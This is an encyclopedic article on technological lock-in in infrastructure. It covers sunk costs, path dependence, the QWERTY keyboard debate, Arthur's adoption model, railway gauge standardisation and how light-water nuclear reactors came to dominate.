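# Technological lock-in in infrastructure and the difficulty of redirecting it

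## What lock-in is and why long-lived systems resist change

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology persists because leaving it costs more than any one decision-maker would gain, even if an alternative would serve better. Economists and historians mostly study it in infrastructure (power stations, railways, gas networks, communication protocols), where equipment lasts for decades and no single owner controls all of it.

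Lock-in is one possible result of path dependence. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. Explaining why a country has certain railways or reactors therefore requires knowing their history as well as current prices. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the modern theory in the 1980s, and Arthur's models showed how a small early lead in adoption can grow until one technology has the whole market. Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick, who surveys their work, stresses that choices people make under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions end.

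The installed base is all the units of a technology in service at a given time. Turnover is the replacement of retiring units with new ones. Switching cost is the expense and losses involved in leaving one technology for another, including new equipment, retraining, and lost compatibility with everyone who keeps the old one. Redirection is a deliberate attempt to move a technology or system already in use to a different design.

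### Equipment already paid for

The simplest source of resistance is sunk cost, money already spent that an owner cannot recover by stopping. Suppose a power plant of an old design costs 30 to build and 30 to run over its life, in any unit of money, while a new design costs 40 to build and 10 to run. On an empty site, a sensible owner builds the new design because it costs 50 in total instead of 60. But if an old plant has just opened there, closing it will not recover the 30 spent on building it. The owner now chooses between spending 30 to run the old plant and 50 to build and run a new one, so the old plant stays until it wears out. To displace it earlier, a new design would have to cost less than 30 in total, half the full cost of the old one.

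Nobody in this example makes a mistake. If the full cost of running the old plant is 30, replacing it early would waste 20. But if the plant also does 25 of damage to other people that its owner does not pay for, it costs society 55, while a clean replacement would cost 50. The owner still compares 30 with 50 and keeps the old plant running.

The long service life of infrastructure is a large part of what makes it hard to redirect. Puffert calls this form of path dependence the most trivial and uninteresting, since it can last no longer than the equipment does. That seems right for a typewriter, but infrastructure can last for decades. If a stock stays constant in size, every unit lasts L years, and the ages are evenly spread, then 1/L of the units retire each year. The share replaced after t years is t/L, until the whole stock has turned over at year L. With a life of 40 years, only 25%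 of the stock has been replaced after ten years, even if every new unit from today onward is of a different design.

| Life of each unit | Replaced after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 years | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 80 years | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

The rule is approximate. Plants built in a single boom retire at about the same time, so the stock barely changes for years and then changes a lot. Growth speeds up the shift. If the 40-year stock also expands by 3% a year and all the additions use the new design, new units make up about 44% of the total after ten years instead of 25%. Owners can also retire equipment early, but then somebody has to bear the extra cost of 20 in the example above.

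### Parts that must fit one another

Lock-in often persists after equipment wears out and its sunk cost no longer matters, because the replacement has to work with everything around it. Economists call this condition technical interrelatedness. When the old plant finally closes, the owner again compares the new design, at 50, with the old one, at 60. If the new design also needs 15 of alterations to neighbouring equipment, its total rises to 65, and the owner builds the old design again. This can happen at every replacement.

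The economist Thorstein Veblen described lock-in in 1915, using the example of the small coal wagons on British railways, which he called "silly little bobtailed carriages". The terminals, tracks and shunting yards had developed alongside the wagons, and a railway could not modernise one without the others. Puffert traces the idea from Veblen through Frankel (1955) to David's work.

Scholars disagree about whether the wagons were inefficient. In the 1990s, Van Vleck defended them as a crude just-in-time system that delivered coal in small lots and saved customers the cost of hauling it by road. Scott replied that few customers benefited from small deliveries. He estimated that larger wagons under the railways' own control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. Puffert mostly sides with Scott and notes that Van Vleck reached her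 smaller figure largely by assuming that ownership and regulation would stay the same.

Collieries and other private firms owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged railways either to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation. Replacing the old wagons would have greatly benefited the system as a whole, but no single owner could obtain that benefit alone. A railway would have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone, so whoever moved first would have paid for new stock and gained almost nothing. The wagons stayed in use for decades, until the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War.

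David listed three conditions for this kind of lock-in: interrelated parts, increasing returns to the use of a common technique, and nearly irreversible investment. The investment creates the switching costs. The other two conditions make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive, since many separate parties have to switch at about the same time.

### Learning, networks and gateways

A technology has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, a paper on why industrial economies stay with fossil fuels, Unruh (2000) sorts these returns into four kinds. Scale economies spread fixed costs over more units. Learning lowers costs and improves performance as makers and users gain experience. Expectations shift because each adoption makes buyers and suppliers more confident that the technology will last. Network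 effects make a product worth more to each user when others use a compatible one. David (1990) grouped the electric dynamo with the computer because each is a node in a physical network whose parts are of little use alone.

Increasing returns eventually taper off. Unruh plots a technology's performance against its adoption as an S-shaped curve, with gains that accelerate early and slow as the market fills. A lead therefore matters most when the competing technologies are new. A late challenger has to match a mature product while its own costs are still those of a new technology.

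A gateway technology, a device or method that lets two incompatible systems work together, can weaken this advantage. The standard example comes from the early electricity industry. Thomas Edison opened his first direct-current system at Pearl Street in New York in 1882. Direct current could travel less than two kilometres, so a city needed many small stations. Alternating current, with transformers, could travel much further, and the two systems competed hard between 1887 and 1892. But by then direct-current mains ran under the streets and workshops had direct-current motors.

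The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current, connected the two systems. A utility could build one large alternating-current station and still supply its existing direct-current customers. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) traces the converter's influence on American power supply between 1890 and 1910, when alternating current expanded and direct current lost its place. A gateway technology like the converter therefore need not preserve both of the systems it connects. It lowers the switching cost and divides one large change into many small ones, and the system with the better prospects can then absorb the other piece by piece. A drop-in substitute, which works in existing equipment with little or no alteration, makes a converter unnecessary.

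### Firms, rules and land

Changing an infrastructure system means changing organisations as well as equipment. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany, the historian Thomas Hughes treated engineering schools, banks, regulators and the utilities' own managers as parts of the power system, along with the turbines. As such a system grows, it acquires what Hughes called "technological momentum". Its mass consists of machines, structures and the organisations committed to them, and it has, in his words, "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity".

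*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how Elmer Sperry, an inventor of the gyrocompass, rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill and capital, so he repeatedly had to found a new firm for a new device. Laws can lock in a system even more firmly. Early in the twentieth century, Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, with 10 different frequencies and 32 voltage levels for transmission alone, while Chicago had one consolidated system and low costs. Hughes attributes the difference to Parliament rather than to any shortfall in British science, engineers or machines. From 1882 onward, its electricity laws kept supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties, because those local governments could not regulate or buy a network that ran beyond their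 borders.

Land use may be the slowest component to change. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, uses the American car as an example: once people had built distant suburbs and dismantled public transport, the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served well no longer existed, and returning to the older system became impractical. Hughes wrote that durable objects carry into the future the characteristics people designed into them. Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum* applies this remark to the whole built environment of societies that run on fossil fuels.

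A writer for The Society Pages objects to the word "momentum" because it implies movement, when the usual result is closer to paralysis, and prefers the programmers' terms "legacy" and "lock-in". The objection is fair for old software but fits less well where a system is still expanding along its original lines, as electricity grids were in the period Hughes studied.

Hughes thought that only something on the scale of a war would break a system's momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) cites later work by Hirsh, who holds that social and regulatory movements can also alter momentum significantly when technical change accompanies them. The paper adds phases to Hughes's scheme in which operators of mature systems rearrange them, lose control of them or see them shrink. Its examples of decline include the electric streetcars of American cities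 and British coal. Momentum can therefore be strong or weak, and its presence alone does not predict that a system will last.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these sources of resistance grow with time and use, which suggests acting early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is difficult because, while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, a government could easily have altered the car's design and use in 1908, but could not have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol.

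The dilemma is real but less absolute than it looks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of regulation, argues that new technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms. Regulators already understand what exhaust does in the air, for example, even if the engine is new. The article also counts civil aviation as a success, because a few competent organisations run it and can build precaution into equipment and training. It concedes that controls have usually arrived after the harm had spread, which is tolerable only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

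Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable, or "corrigible", by preferring choices whose errors show up quickly and cost little to undo. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He also advised keeping several technical options open, and choosing options with low fixed costs wherever the cost of a later correction is unknown. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found these in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large plants to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast appears to have been correct.

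His advice can conflict with ordinary cost comparison. In the earlier example, the new plant is cheaper overall but harder to replace once built. Its sunk cost is 40, compared with 30 for the old design, and it then costs 10 to run, so any successor would have to cost less than 10 in total to displace it.

Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs money. Croy (1996) objected in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that deciding how much flexibility to buy requires a forecast of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody has. Of the two plants, the old design costs 10 more if all goes well and loses 10 less if the owner must close the plant on opening day, so it is the better choice only when the chance of closure exceeds one half. Collingridge answered that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without predicting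 its surroundings. That is enough to rank the two plants, since anyone can read capital cost and unit size off a design, but not to determine what the difference is worth. Croy proposed, more modestly, that while knowledge is poor, developers should pursue several designs at once and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

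## Keyboards and railway gauges: the dispute over whether lock-in is real

Sunk cost and interlocking parts explain why old equipment can outlast its usefulness, but they do not show that markets often settle on the worse of two technologies and stay with it. Economists have argued over that stronger claim since the 1980s, and much of the argument has been about the layout of the typewriter keyboard.

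### David's account of the keyboard

The QWERTY layout is named after the first six letters of its top row. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The type bars on Sholes's machine struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. If a bar stuck near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce these jams and arrived at something close to QWERTY. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. The top row now held every letter of TYPE WRITER, which let salesmen type the brand name quickly.

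QWERTY's early lead was small. A machine cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival makers had also designed machines without type bars, which removed the original reason for the layout. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, used a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

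David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that the available typists could use, and learners chose the layout that most offices had. Few employers would pay to train typists on a different layout, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. Meanwhile, rearranging a machine's keys was getting cheaper and retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

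David also claimed, more boldly, that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence was the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining a group of typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. One can accept David's history without agreeing that the wrong system won.

### Arthur's model

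David compared the spread of a keyboard to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws have a large effect, but the final share of red can be anything from 0 to 1. One colour takes over completely only if the feedback is stronger, so that the chance of drawing the more common colour exceeds its share of the urn.

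Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* how ordinary buyers could produce feedback that strong. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Two equally common types of adopter, one preferring A and the other B, arrive in random order. Each adopter chooses the technology that offers them the higher return at that moment, and each technology's return rises as more people adopt it.

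In a numerical version that Puffert adapts from Arthur, an adopter's favourite technology is initially worth 10 and the alternative 8. Each past adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, so a lead of 20 adoptions cancels the initial difference of 2. The payoffs below are for an adopter who prefers B.

| Past adoptions of A | Past adoptions of B | A is worth | B is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
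| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 30 | 20 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 13 | 13 | Tie |
| 60 | 30 | 14 | 13 | A |
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 13 | A |

Until A leads by 20, each type chooses its favourite, so the lead rises or falls by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Once the lead reaches 20, assuming ties go to the leader, both types choose A and every arrival adds to the lead.

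Let p(k) be A's chance of winning when it leads by k. The next adopter is equally likely to move the lead to k + 1 or k − 1, so p(k) is the average of p(k + 1) and p(k − 1). This means p(k) must rise in a straight line from 0 at a lead of −20 to 1 at a lead of +20, which gives p(k) = (20 + k)/40. Each technology wins half the time from an even start, and a head start of 10 raises the leader's chance to 75%. The same reasoning shows that the market closes after an average of 400 − k² further adoptions, which is 400 from an even start and 300 with a head start of 10.

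The market can close on a very small lead. A lead of 20 after 400 adoptions means 210 against 190, a market share of 52.5%. Stronger returns close the market sooner. If each adoption adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 10 is enough and the average wait falls from 400 adoptions to 100, which leaves much less time to find out which technology is better. Preferences also affect which technology wins. If those who prefer A value it at 4 above B, they keep choosing A until B leads by 40, and A wins two times in three.

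The cost of reversing the outcome grows with every adoption. At a lead of 50, a subsidy to B must exceed 3 to win over even the adopters who prefer B, and at a lead of 200 it must exceed 18. Arthur's example is an island where every driver has come to use the same side of the road. A small payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch. But a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winner, so a government that wants to keep both in use has little room for error.

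In the published version of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concludes that chance can commit an economy to a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily change. This happens only when returns increase with adoption. If past adoptions do not affect the payoff, each type of adopter keeps choosing its favourite technology and the market shares approach one half. If they lower the payoff, as when the best dam sites run out, a lead corrects itself.

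The result needs several other assumptions. Adopters must replace worn-out equipment at once, so they cannot wait for a technology to improve, and they keep what they choose. Their payoff depends on past adoptions and not on later ones. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win early customers. The returns also have to keep rising. Arthur notes that A and B can share the market indefinitely if learning runs out at different levels for each. In *Innovation and Lock-in*, Cantner and Vannuccini (2016) build a model in which continuing improvements to the alternatives can reverse a move toward monopoly. But lock-in can be stronger if payoffs also depend on later adoptions, because people may then choose a technology simply because they expect others to choose it.

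### The typing trials

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the typing records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak and given 18 others extra practice on QWERTY. It measured the Dvorak typists on the first and last days of training, but compared the QWERTY typists' average over the first four days with their average over the last four, which understates their improvement. August Dvorak apparently supervised the research in some capacity, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, an article on the general-interest website Interesting Thing of the Day.

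Earle Strong ran another trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, with ten typists in each group. *Dvorak keyboard layout*, an unsigned account of the trial, reports that the group retrained on Dvorak needed 100 hours to regain its old speed. Strong then gave a matched QWERTY group extra practice while the Dvorak group continued training. He found no benefit from Dvorak in typing speed or training speed. Supporters of Dvorak call this trial biased as well.

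Puffert's survey gives smaller estimates of the advantage than David had cited. Liebowitz and Margolis found ergonomic studies that put it at 2% to 6% at most, and the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Over a career, though, even a small advantage could make up for the time spent retraining. A typist who loses 100 hours to retraining and then works 5% faster makes up the loss in 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time typing. So the claim that retraining never recovers the time it takes rests mainly on Strong's finding, from a small trial, that his typists gained nothing.

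Later experience partly supports the critics. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard to Dvorak. Anyone with such a machine could change layouts without waiting for others, yet QWERTY has kept almost the whole market. If the gain were as large as the Navy reported, far more people would probably have switched by now.

David's explanation of how QWERTY won is better supported than his claim that it was the wrong choice. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards had won well-known speed contests, which undermines the popular story that a single contest decided the matter. David had given that contest a smaller role, as an advertisement for touch typing. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that sellers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert notes that they offered no evidence that sellers did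 so in the years that mattered. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability tests and electronic searches to examine stories about the layout's origins, and found strong support for David and Arthur's view that it was path dependent. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) found that QWERTY and national variants such as the French AZERTY were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and machines of their time. The two findings are compatible, since a layout can suit its first users well and still owe its later dominance to having come early.

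### Three degrees of path dependence

Arthur's basic model implies no waste, because neither technology is better for everyone. He used a second example, in which all adopters are alike, to show that waste was possible. A is worth 10 to its first adopters and 1 more after every ten adoptions. B starts at 4 but gains 3 after every ten. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B stays at 4 without adopters. A hundred adopters then get a total of 1,450 from A, but would have got 1,750 from B.

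Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this example in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), asking why nobody would act on the payoffs if people knew them. A firm that owned B would have to pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each to match A, a total of 90. The next ten would be indifferent, and from the 31st adopter onward B would be worth at least 13 against A's 10, so the firm could recover the 90 by charging those later adopters. If nobody knows the payoffs, the inferior technology can still win, but then nobody could have avoided the mistake. The mistake is avoidable only if somebody knows enough to choose correctly, and Liebowitz and Margolis considered it very unlikely that such a person would fail to profit from the knowledge.

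They then divided path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence means only that earlier choices affect later ones, with no loss. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life, and nothing is wrong with that.
- In the second degree, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time. People may regret it, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient.
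- The third degree is a remediable error. A better outcome was known and attainable, at the time or later, at a cost lower than the benefit, and people still did not reach it.

In their view, only the third kind would count as a market failure, and they accused David and Arthur of using evidence for the milder kinds to make the third sound plausible. David's phrase "wrong system" and the Navy's ten-day repayment do read like a claim that the error was remediable. Puffert thinks they read too much into one sentence, but he also accepts that the cost of leaving QWERTY probably exceeds the benefit.

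David replied in later papers that the third category is incoherent. He and Arthur define lock-in as a stable outcome that the people inside it cannot profitably leave, so asking for examples they could profitably leave is asking for something the definition rules out. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers, had already said that the model applies where people have limited information. Liebowitz and Margolis would assign most such cases to the second degree and regard them as ordinary economics. The two sides therefore agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, adds that path dependence differs from sensitivity to initial conditions, the phrase on which Liebowitz and Margolis build their definitions. Arthur's model illustrates the difference, since it can start from the same position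 every time and still produce different winners.

Private ownership also has limits as a remedy. Nobody owned the QWERTY layout the way the imaginary firm owns B. Even an owner can recover only the benefits that customers will pay for, which rarely include cleaner air for people living near a power plant.

British coal wagons are probably the best candidate for a remediable error. Larger wagons would have saved a great deal, and they arrived soon after nationalisation ended the divided ownership that had blocked them. Puffert calls this a failure of both institutions and markets. He concedes that the case meets the strict test only if the savings also exceeded the cost of changing the law and the ownership, which nobody has calculated. This points to a weakness in the test, because if every obstacle to a change counts as a cost, the survival of an old technology can always serve as evidence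 that replacing it was not worthwhile.

### Video recorders and laboratory markets

The contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Arthur had suggested that shops stocked more films for the more common format, which attracted more buyers, and that the market might have picked the format with the worse picture. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the formats differed mainly in cassette size. Sony's cassette was the size of a paperback and recorded for an hour. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so it could always offer a better combination of picture quality and playing time. RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, and it began selling a four-hour VHS recorder in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, despite Sony's two-year head start.

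This refutes the idea that a superior Betamax lost by accident. VHS won its lead on a feature that buyers wanted, but increasing returns then turned that lead into a monopoly. Puffert cites a 1992 study by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. The film rental market developed too late to explain the initial lead, but it does explain why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax instead of keeping a smaller share.

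Laboratory experiments can establish which product is better, a point that history leaves open, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used such experiments in 2009 to test how often people stay with an inferior product, and found no cases. They concluded that such traps exist "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). The result counts against the view that increasing returns alone regularly trap people who can see a better option. It is weaker evidence about infrastructure, because a laboratory session cannot reproduce a network that took fifty years to build or a harm that nobody recognised at the start.

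### Railway gauges

Track gauge, the distance between the rails, provides a physical test of lock-in. An ordinary train built for one gauge cannot run on another, so every break of gauge, where two gauges meet, visibly adds time and labour.

More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. In Puffert's account, it comes from a group of horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America. A rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If that team had won, much of the world might now use its gauge.

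Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's. From the late 1830s locomotive builders found his gauge cramped, and engineers chose broader ones for several new regions. Changes in locomotive design soon removed most of the advantage of broader gauges. In the 1860s narrow gauges became popular because they allowed sharper curves through mountains. But a new line nearly always copied the gauge of the railway it connected to, so each region's first choice spread outward until it met a neighbour's. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use.

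On 31 May and 1 June 1886, crews in the southern United States moved one rail about three inches inward on more than 11,000 miles of track, which brought the region's 5-foot lines close enough to the northern gauge for trains to run through. The companies had agreed on the date and the new width, so none had to switch alone. Narrowing the track also required no wider tunnels or longer sleepers. Puffert attributes standardisation across North America to growing long-distance trade, the merger of lines into larger systems, and cooperation among the railways that stayed independent. The remedies that worked here are the ones Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

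They worked less well elsewhere. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century, until 1892. Australia and Argentina each ended up with three regional standards, and breaks of gauge remain between France and Spain and along most outer borders of the former Russian and Soviet empires. The cost of conversion rises with the amount of track and rolling stock, while the benefit depends on how much traffic crosses from one gauge to the other. Where a network had grown large before that traffic mattered, converting it was often no longer worthwhile. In Spain, an estimated cost of $5 billion (a figure now many years out of date) was enough to rule out conversion even as trade with the rest of Europe grew.

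European governments have mostly built new standard-gauge lines beside the old networks instead of converting them. Spain has used the standard gauge for its high-speed lines since 1992, with gauge-changing trains that can continue onto the older broad-gauge routes. Rail Baltica is a new standard-gauge line through Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, whose existing railways use the Russian gauge. A 2024 European Union regulation requires most new lines on the main trans-European network to be standard gauge and requires countries with other gauges to assess conversion. In 2025 Finland's government announced plans to convert, beginning in the north near the Swedish border, but did not expect construction to start until the 2030s.

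### Why proof is rare

Persistence is easy to find in these cases. Puffert observes that early history still shapes the railway gauge in every significant part of the world, and that wherever one gauge replaced several others, it was among the earliest. But he does not attribute the resulting waste to market failure, because the builders could not have foreseen how traffic and technology would develop. More of the waste came from having several gauges at once than from Stephenson's choice of width. Even engineers who would now prefer a broader gauge do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

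Proving that the losing technology was better is much harder, partly because of increasing returns themselves. If a technology improves through use, its performance when it lost is weak evidence of how good it could have become. Robin Cowan faced this problem in his study of nuclear reactors, and he claimed only that other designs might have been superior with equal development. Keyboards and track gauges are unusually easy to compare because their designs barely change with use, but even there the measured advantages of the losing designs are small or disputed.

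The dispute also stems partly from how scholars have used the idea. In *Theorizing Path Dependence*, a review of the field, Dobusch and Schüßler (2012) complain that authors have often applied the label "path dependence" based on anecdotes, and they ask anyone who uses it to identify the feedback at work. David's account of touch typists and Puffert's account of connecting railways both do this.

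People can decide whether to redirect a system without proving that the original choice was a mistake. To decide whether to give up the 5-foot gauge adopted decades earlier, the southern railways needed to know what through traffic would be worth, what it would cost to move the rails, and whether their neighbours would move theirs on the same two days.

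## Light-water nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors change a great deal with use because builders and operators learn from each one, so they fit Arthur's model of competing technologies more closely than keyboards and track gauges do. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to sustain the chain reaction and carry away its heat. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced their dominance largely to the US Navy, which developed them early for submarines, and argued that an inferior technology may have won.

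### Moderators and coolants

When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and several fast neutrons. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains the reaction, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. A fluid called the coolant carries heat out of the core.

In a light-water reactor, ordinary water is both the coolant and the moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. A pressurised-water reactor keeps this water liquid and uses it to boil a separate supply, while a boiling-water reactor sends steam from the core straight to the turbine. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that natural uranium, which is only 0.7% uranium-235, cannot sustain a reaction in it. Light-water reactors therefore need enriched fuel, usually containing 3% to 5% uranium-235. Heavy water, made with a heavier form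 of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so Canada's Candu reactors can run on natural uranium. The first British and French power reactors, which used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide gas as the coolant, could also run on natural uranium.

| | Light water | Heavy water (Candu) | Gas-graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Graphite |
| Coolant | The same water | Heavy water in separate tubes | Carbon dioxide |
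| Fuel | Enriched uranium | Natural uranium | Natural, later slightly enriched |
| Heat per litre of core | 50 to 100 kW | About 10 kW | 1 to 3 kW |
| What holds the pressure | One large steel vessel | Several hundred narrow tubes | A steel or concrete vessel |

Cowan compares the reactors' safety on power density, the pressure vessel and the effects of losing coolant. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power. A light-water core concentrates that heat in a small space, so the fuel can overheat within minutes if a large pipe breaks and the emergency pumps fail. A gas-graphite core is far larger for the same output, and its graphite absorbs heat, which gives operators more time.

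A light-water reactor also depends on a single steel vessel, and no backup system could compensate if it burst. A Candu reactor uses many pressure tubes, so one can fail while the others hold. When a water-cooled system loses pressure, the water flashes into steam, which cools the fuel poorly. A gas coolant cannot boil, so it keeps removing some heat even at low pressure.

Light-water reactors have some safety advantages over other designs. The water is both coolant and moderator, so losing it stops the chain reaction. In a Candu, the moderator sits in a separate tank, and if coolant is lost, the reaction speeds up briefly until the shutdown systems act. Hot graphite can react with air, and in 1957 a graphite reactor that made plutonium at Windscale in England caught fire.

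### From submarines to power stations

According to Cowan, engineers in 1955 considered about 100 types of reactor practicable. The US Navy had already chosen light water for its submarines. Diesel submarines had to surface or raise a breathing tube to get air for their engines, and after the war the Navy worked on several ways to avoid this. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its reactor programme, settled on light water before some of the studies of other designs were complete. Light-water reactors have a high power density, which is an advantage inside a hull but a drawback in an accident.

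Westinghouse built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955. General Electric built a sodium-cooled reactor for the second, the *Seawolf*. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, describes the sodium-cooled reactor as superior on paper but less reliable in service, and the Navy standardised on pressurised water.

The move to civilian nuclear power owed much to the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and American officials did not want to lose the race for peaceful nuclear power as well. When a reactor that Rickover was designing for an aircraft carrier came under threat, he proposed a civilian plant as a fallback, partly because the work would help with any later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled American nuclear research and fuel, wanted more research first, but the government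 overrode it. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a pressurised-water reactor from Westinghouse.

Naval orders gave the manufacturers more experience than any rival. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, while Westinghouse and General Electric had completed or begun eight power reactors in Europe and America. Washington also subsidised reactors in Europe through an agreement with Euratom, the nuclear counterpart of the European Economic Community. The subsidies covered only reactor types already tested in the United States, which in practice favoured the same two companies.

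The companies then cut their prices. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey under a turnkey contract, which fixed the price in advance and left the builder to pay for any overrun. It promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a US cent), 60% below the cost the AEC had quoted the year before. John McKitterick, the company's head of corporate planning, later explained that General Electric feared a competing technology would overtake its own if utilities were slow to order. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) report in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history prepared for the US Department of Energy, that the two manufacturers lost heavily on 14 turnkey plants. This kind of pricing, which Arthur's basic model leaves out, gave the two firms their early lead.

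According to Cowan, American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965, a rush known as the "bandwagon market". Utilities relied largely on promises when they ordered. In 1968, the biggest light-water reactor with a full year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that American utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants of both light-water types were running.

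American and European buyers, neither of whom had much operating experience to go on, also took each other's choices as evidence that light-water reactors were good. American utilities saw Europeans giving up their own designs, and Europeans saw the rush of American orders.

### Britain, France and Canada

Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, so countries without large enrichment plants had good reason to start with other designs. Britain and France also wanted plutonium for weapons, and Lindberg points out that gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors suited this because operators could change the fuel while the reactor was running. Britain opened its first gas-graphite power station, Calder Hall, in 1956. For several years, gas-cooled reactors looked more likely than light-water reactors to dominate the market.

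France had hoped that Euratom would spread the French gas-graphite design across Europe, but in 1969 the country abandoned the design and began to build pressurised-water reactors under licence from Westinghouse. The national utility had wanted the change because it expected cheaper power, while the atomic energy commission had defended the French design.

Britain took longer to adopt light water. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), a hotter-running successor to its first stations. The first one ordered, Dungeness B, did not supply electricity until 1983. In 1974 the government turned to a British heavy-water design, but dropped it within four years. Its nuclear authority had rated that design above light water for development potential as early as 1962. By the end of the 1970s the government had approved a move to pressurised water, along with two last AGR stations. Cowan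 argues that light water was by then too far ahead for other designs to catch up. He adds that the AGRs proved more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s, too late to affect the choice.

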